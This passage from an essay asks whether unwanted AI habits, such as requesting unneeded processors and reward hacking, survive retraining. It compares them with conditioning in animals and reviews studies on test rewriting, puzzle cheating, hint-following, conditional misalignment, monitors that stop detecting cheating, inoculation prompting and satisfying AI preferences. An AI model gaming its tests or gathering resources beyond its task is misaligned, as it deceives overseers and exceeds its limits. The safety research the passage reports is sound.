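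Extinction in animals doesn't erase the original learning either. *The computational nature of memory modification* reports wide agreement that the Rescorla–Wagner model, a classic theory of conditioning, is wrong to treat extinction as unlearning, because the response can return. It may return after a rest (*spontaneous recovery*), after the food is presented again by itself (*reinstatement*), or when the animal goes back to the place where it first learned the response (*renewal*). According to *Minding the Gap*, learned responses spread readily to new settings, while extinction tends to stay tied to the setting where it happened.

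An old response can also return when a newer one stops being rewarded. Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik (2026) call this *resurgence* in *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery*. *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats* describes rats that learned to press the middle one of seven levers, and then to pull a chain instead. When pulling the chain was no longer rewarded either, the rats temporarily went back to the levers and spread their presses across them much as they had in training.

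Spontaneous recovery has no obvious counterpart in a model with fixed weights, but something like resurgence occurs in training. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) let two small language models rewrite the tests that graded their programs. The models often tried this from the first training step, but their rewritten tests contained checks that their own programs failed. After about 10 steps they mostly stopped rewriting the tests and tried to solve the problems, which were hard for them. From about step 25 they returned to rewriting the tests, now with versions that any program would pass, and this soon became their main strategy.

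Whether and when the models went back to cheating depended on how much reward they could earn honestly. When Wu and Tang limited the number of correct solutions that could count toward each update, the models resumed cheating sooner. With easier problems, one model never resumed, but the other, which solved fewer of them, did. The comparison with the rats is loose, because the models' new cheat worked and the rats' old lever did not. Still, an agent that had stopped requesting processors might start again if its tasks became too hard to finish without them.

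### When acquiring is penalized

A penalty reduces the habit more slowly as the habit becomes rarer, so training is likely to leave a trace of it. In the supplies example, a disadvantage of 0.1 takes about 250 units of time to reduce gathering from 95 to 5 percent, and nearly 5,000 more to reduce it to 0.1 percent.

A behavior that a model has only faintly learned can return if later training rewards it. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models number puzzles in program files and the ability to alter the puzzle or its test. Before reinforcement learning, the models imitated about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, about 1.2 percent of which cheated. The models began reinforcement learning with almost no cheating, but several learned to cheat within 100 steps. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, eventually cheated on more than 96 percent of puzzles. It did not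 learn to cheat when the researchers skipped the imitation stage, and its cheating stayed near zero when they kept that stage but removed the cheating examples.

In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the researchers tested persistence more directly. They trained models to follow misleading hints in multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a senior researcher had chosen E. The hints led GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to abandon 70.3 percent of the answers it otherwise got right, up from 26.1 percent before this training. The researchers then trained the habit away, and finally gave the model one of two further kinds of training:

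| How they trained the habit away | Rate afterward | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | After 2,000 examples of following hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating honest answers | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

The researchers' method, PEARL, is a version of GRPO that starts some attempts partway through a recorded bad answer and rewards the model for recovering. A developer could similarly start a coding agent with processors it doesn't need and reward it for releasing them.

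The habit returned only partly. Unrelated training left its rate well below the original model's 26.1 percent. The training that created the habit also used 2,000 examples and produced a rate of 70.3 percent. If the two rounds of training were otherwise alike, the model relearned the habit less readily than it first learned it, which counts against the idea that the habit had remained intact but hidden.

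A penalty can also fail altogether, as it did with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. GRPO gave the model +1 for the right answer and −1 for the hinted one, yet the rate at which it followed hints rose from 71.9 to 74.8 percent. He et al. attribute the failure to a lack of contrast among the model's attempts, as in the earlier account of entrenchment. When a short round of imitation training preceded GRPO, the rate fell to 1.3 percent.

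### When training moves on

A direct penalty had failed to remove the habit from this model, but training it on the unrelated reasoning examples then cut its rate from 74.8 to 5.2 percent. Because tasks share weights, an update for a new task can weaken an old habit, strengthen it, or leave it unchanged.

Later reinforcement learning may be especially likely to leave an existing habit in place. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on math, science questions or the use of software tools. With reinforcement learning, the model improved at the new task while its scores on unrelated tests hardly changed. It lost much more of its earlier ability with imitation training. They attribute this to reinforcement learning's use of the model's own attempts, which tends to lead to a solution close to what the model already does. If habits last as abilities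 do, a habit of requesting processors could easily survive a later round of reinforcement on something else. Barzdukas and colleagues' models likewise kept refusing questions from later years through two rounds of further training.

But reinforcement learning doesn't always preserve earlier abilities. In *RL Forgets!* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models lost some of theirs when trained with reinforcement learning on a sequence of five recent tasks involving images, including navigation and financial charts. GRPO's usual KL penalty didn't prevent this, because it measures how far the model has drifted on the current task rather than on the earlier ones. Both studies measured abilities, so neither directly shows how long an unwanted habit would last.

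Later training can also remove a habit in most settings but leave it in the one where it formed. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which also made it give harmful answers to ordinary questions. After they trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat, it almost never gave harmful answers to the standard test questions. When they asked it to format its answers like Python code, the rate was ten times higher, though still only 0.41 percent.

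This resembles renewal in animals, but on a very small scale. The effect was much larger when the researchers mixed the two kinds of data from the start. With 20 percent insecure code, GPT-4o gave harmful answers less than 0.4 percent of the time on the standard questions and 22.3 percent of the time with the code format. The model had mostly learned to confine its harmful answers to the code format. A developer who has retrained an agent to stop requesting processors should therefore test it on jobs that resemble those where the requests were rewarded.

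### Charging for resources and varying tasks

It may be easier to keep a habit from forming. The most direct way is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each resource. In the earlier example, where processors helped on 30 percent of tasks, any penalty between 0.06 and 0.2 means that requesting them every time lowers the average reward, while requesting them only when they help still raises it. With these figures, the developer has some room for error. Processors are easy to count, but saved passwords and permissions are harder, and an agent penalized only for processors could still form a habit of collecting those.

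Khalifa and colleagues deducted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward for a puzzle solved by cheating. Even after the largest deduction, cheating earned more than an honest failure. The deductions nevertheless kept cheating below 20 percent, and the model's honest performance kept improving. They also affected the model's behavior on tasks outside the training. On one set of programming problems, the share of apparently successful solutions that involved cheating was 38 percent after training without a deduction and 15 percent after training with the largest one.

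A penalty for cheating probably works better when it lowers the reward than when it acts directly on the model's internal signals. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) compares these two ways of using a monitor that reads a model's internal activity. Lowering the reward whenever the monitor detected cheating kept cheating near zero in all three runs. Most of the methods that directly penalized the internal signals worked at first but later failed, and by step 720 the monitors in those runs no longer detected examples of cheating that they had flagged earlier.

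Developers can also vary the tasks so that acquiring resources often doesn't raise the reward. By the earlier calculation, no general tendency to make requests develops if requests lower the reward in half of the task families as much as they raise it in the other half. Requests have to carry a penalty to lower the reward, so variety works best together with one. Wu and Tang's results suggest that it also helps to include enough tasks the agent can finish with the resources it already has.

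### Asking for the unwanted behavior

In *inoculation prompting*, the developer adds an instruction requesting the unwanted behavior to each training prompt, then removes the instruction before anyone uses the model. For the coding agent, every training task might include the line "take as many processors as you like."

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) propose in *Inoculation Prompting* that the instruction works by making the behavior less surprising. If the instruction already makes the model likely to behave this way, training puts less pressure on it to change its behavior everywhere. In imitation training with a softmax, the push on the imitated action's score is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the action's current probability. An instruction that raised *p* from 5 to 90 percent would cut the push from 0.95 to 0.10. In reinforcement learning, a helpful action's advantage shrinks in the same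 way, as in the supplies example.

Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training data included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. They also taught another model an invented association between a name and a way of writing. A prompt that relied on this association worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned the association, which supports their explanation.

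Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues developed the same method at the same time. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), they trained a 7-billion-parameter model entirely on programs written only to pass one visible test. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model wrote correct programs more often than it had before training. Across four comparisons, prompts that drew out more of the unwanted behavior before training generally gave better protection, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. But the prompts protected the 7-billion-parameter model even though none of them had made it cheat before training, so the surprise account may be incomplete. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work that attributes part of the effect to using any fixed prompt in training, which ties the behavior to that prompt. That can't fully explain the effect either, because irrelevant instructions, such as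 one not to use the language C#, worked much less well.

Inoculation has several drawbacks. It can be sensitive to the exact wording of the instruction. Wichers and colleagues lost much of the benefit when they changed "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to begin with "Respond as if". Two of their six models also became more willing to misbehave on request. In the puzzle experiments by Khalifa and colleagues, inoculation nearly eliminated cheating once they removed the instruction, but honest performance dropped early in training and only partly recovered.

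The most serious drawback of inoculation may be the leftover behavior, which a prompt can bring back. Dubiński and colleagues used a set of examples that led GPT-4.1 to call itself Hitler 31 percent of the time when questions came in a particular format. Inoculation reduced the rate to 1 percent or less in seven of ten models. In the nine models where inoculation had worked, restoring the inoculation prompt raised the rate to nearly 100 percent. Some of the models also responded to a prompt with the opposite meaning, "Never adopt any unexpected characters." By analogy, telling an inoculated coding agent not to take extra processors might lead it to request them. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) offers a partial remedy. Pairing some of the inoculation prompts with good answers reduced the leftover behavior in every setting tested.

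Wichers and Tan used only imitation training. MacDiarmid and colleagues got good results with a similar instruction in reinforcement learning, and Anthropic has since used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. But *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* describes its protection against cheating in reinforcement learning as "only partial."

### Satisfying the preference

Redwood Research's 2026 essay *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests that developers could make some unintended motives tolerable by satisfying them. It compares these motives to hunger, which evolved in people and would lead most of them to lie or steal if they had no other way to eat. Hunger does no harm in people who are well fed, so societies try to make sure that people can eat without breaking the rules. The essay also gives the example of a hungry dog, which works hard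 for treats while its trainer is watching but is less helpful when the trainer is out of sight or someone has spilled the food.

In the main example, an AI wants high reward and doesn't care whether the resulting update reaches the deployed model. After every task, developers give it the full reward on a copy of the weights that they never deploy, unless they catch it undermining their control. They look for a reward that the AI values as much as, say, a 99 percent chance of the outcome it most wants among those they can easily provide.

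Whether payment would work against resource acquisition depends on why the agent requests resources. An agent that wants processors only to pass its tests will stop requesting them once it has enough. If the requests are pure habit, starting a job triggers one however many processors the agent already has, so there is no want for payment to satisfy. Redwood Research accepts that some cheating is probably "hardwired" in this way and that payment won't prevent it.

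If the agent values processors for themselves, the number needed to satisfy it depends on whether its appetite levels off. Suppose it values *n* processors at 1 − e^(−*n*/4). Then 19 processors give it more than 99 percent of the maximum value, and a developer could lend it that many on an isolated machine at little cost. If each processor is instead worth as much as the last and the data center has 10,000, reaching 99 percent takes 9,900. Training without a penalty for requests might produce an appetite with no limit, so adding a penalty could also make any leftover appetite easier to satisfy.

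Redwood Research lists other risks. A satisfied AI might work less hard, and training it to work harder could leave it dissatisfied again. If it also had more ambitious aims, those would drive its behavior once the easily satisfied ones were met.

### Inspecting and retraining

Optimists can reply that a bad habit need not last, because developers can test a model, change its rewards and train it again. Evolution had no such way to examine a squirrel's brain and correct it. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, gives an example. The developers noticed early that the model tended to exploit flaws in its training tasks, so they added examples to its training to counter this. They also built an agent to search the tasks for further flaws, and it found many that the model had not exploited in training.

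The results from He and colleagues partly support the optimists, since retraining reduced a strong habit to a few percent. But retraining can act only on behavior that appears in training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a system that adds penalties as it discovers new kinds of cheating, and acknowledges that the system can't prevent cheating before it occurs. Redwood Research says that punishing only the misbehavior developers catch can select for misbehavior that is harder to catch. With a simple habit, the same selection could remove requests that appear in the logs and leave those that don't.

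Developers who look only for flaws that raise a model's score would miss a resource-acquiring habit that has no effect on the score. To find it, they would also have to test the agent on tasks where the resources are plainly useless.
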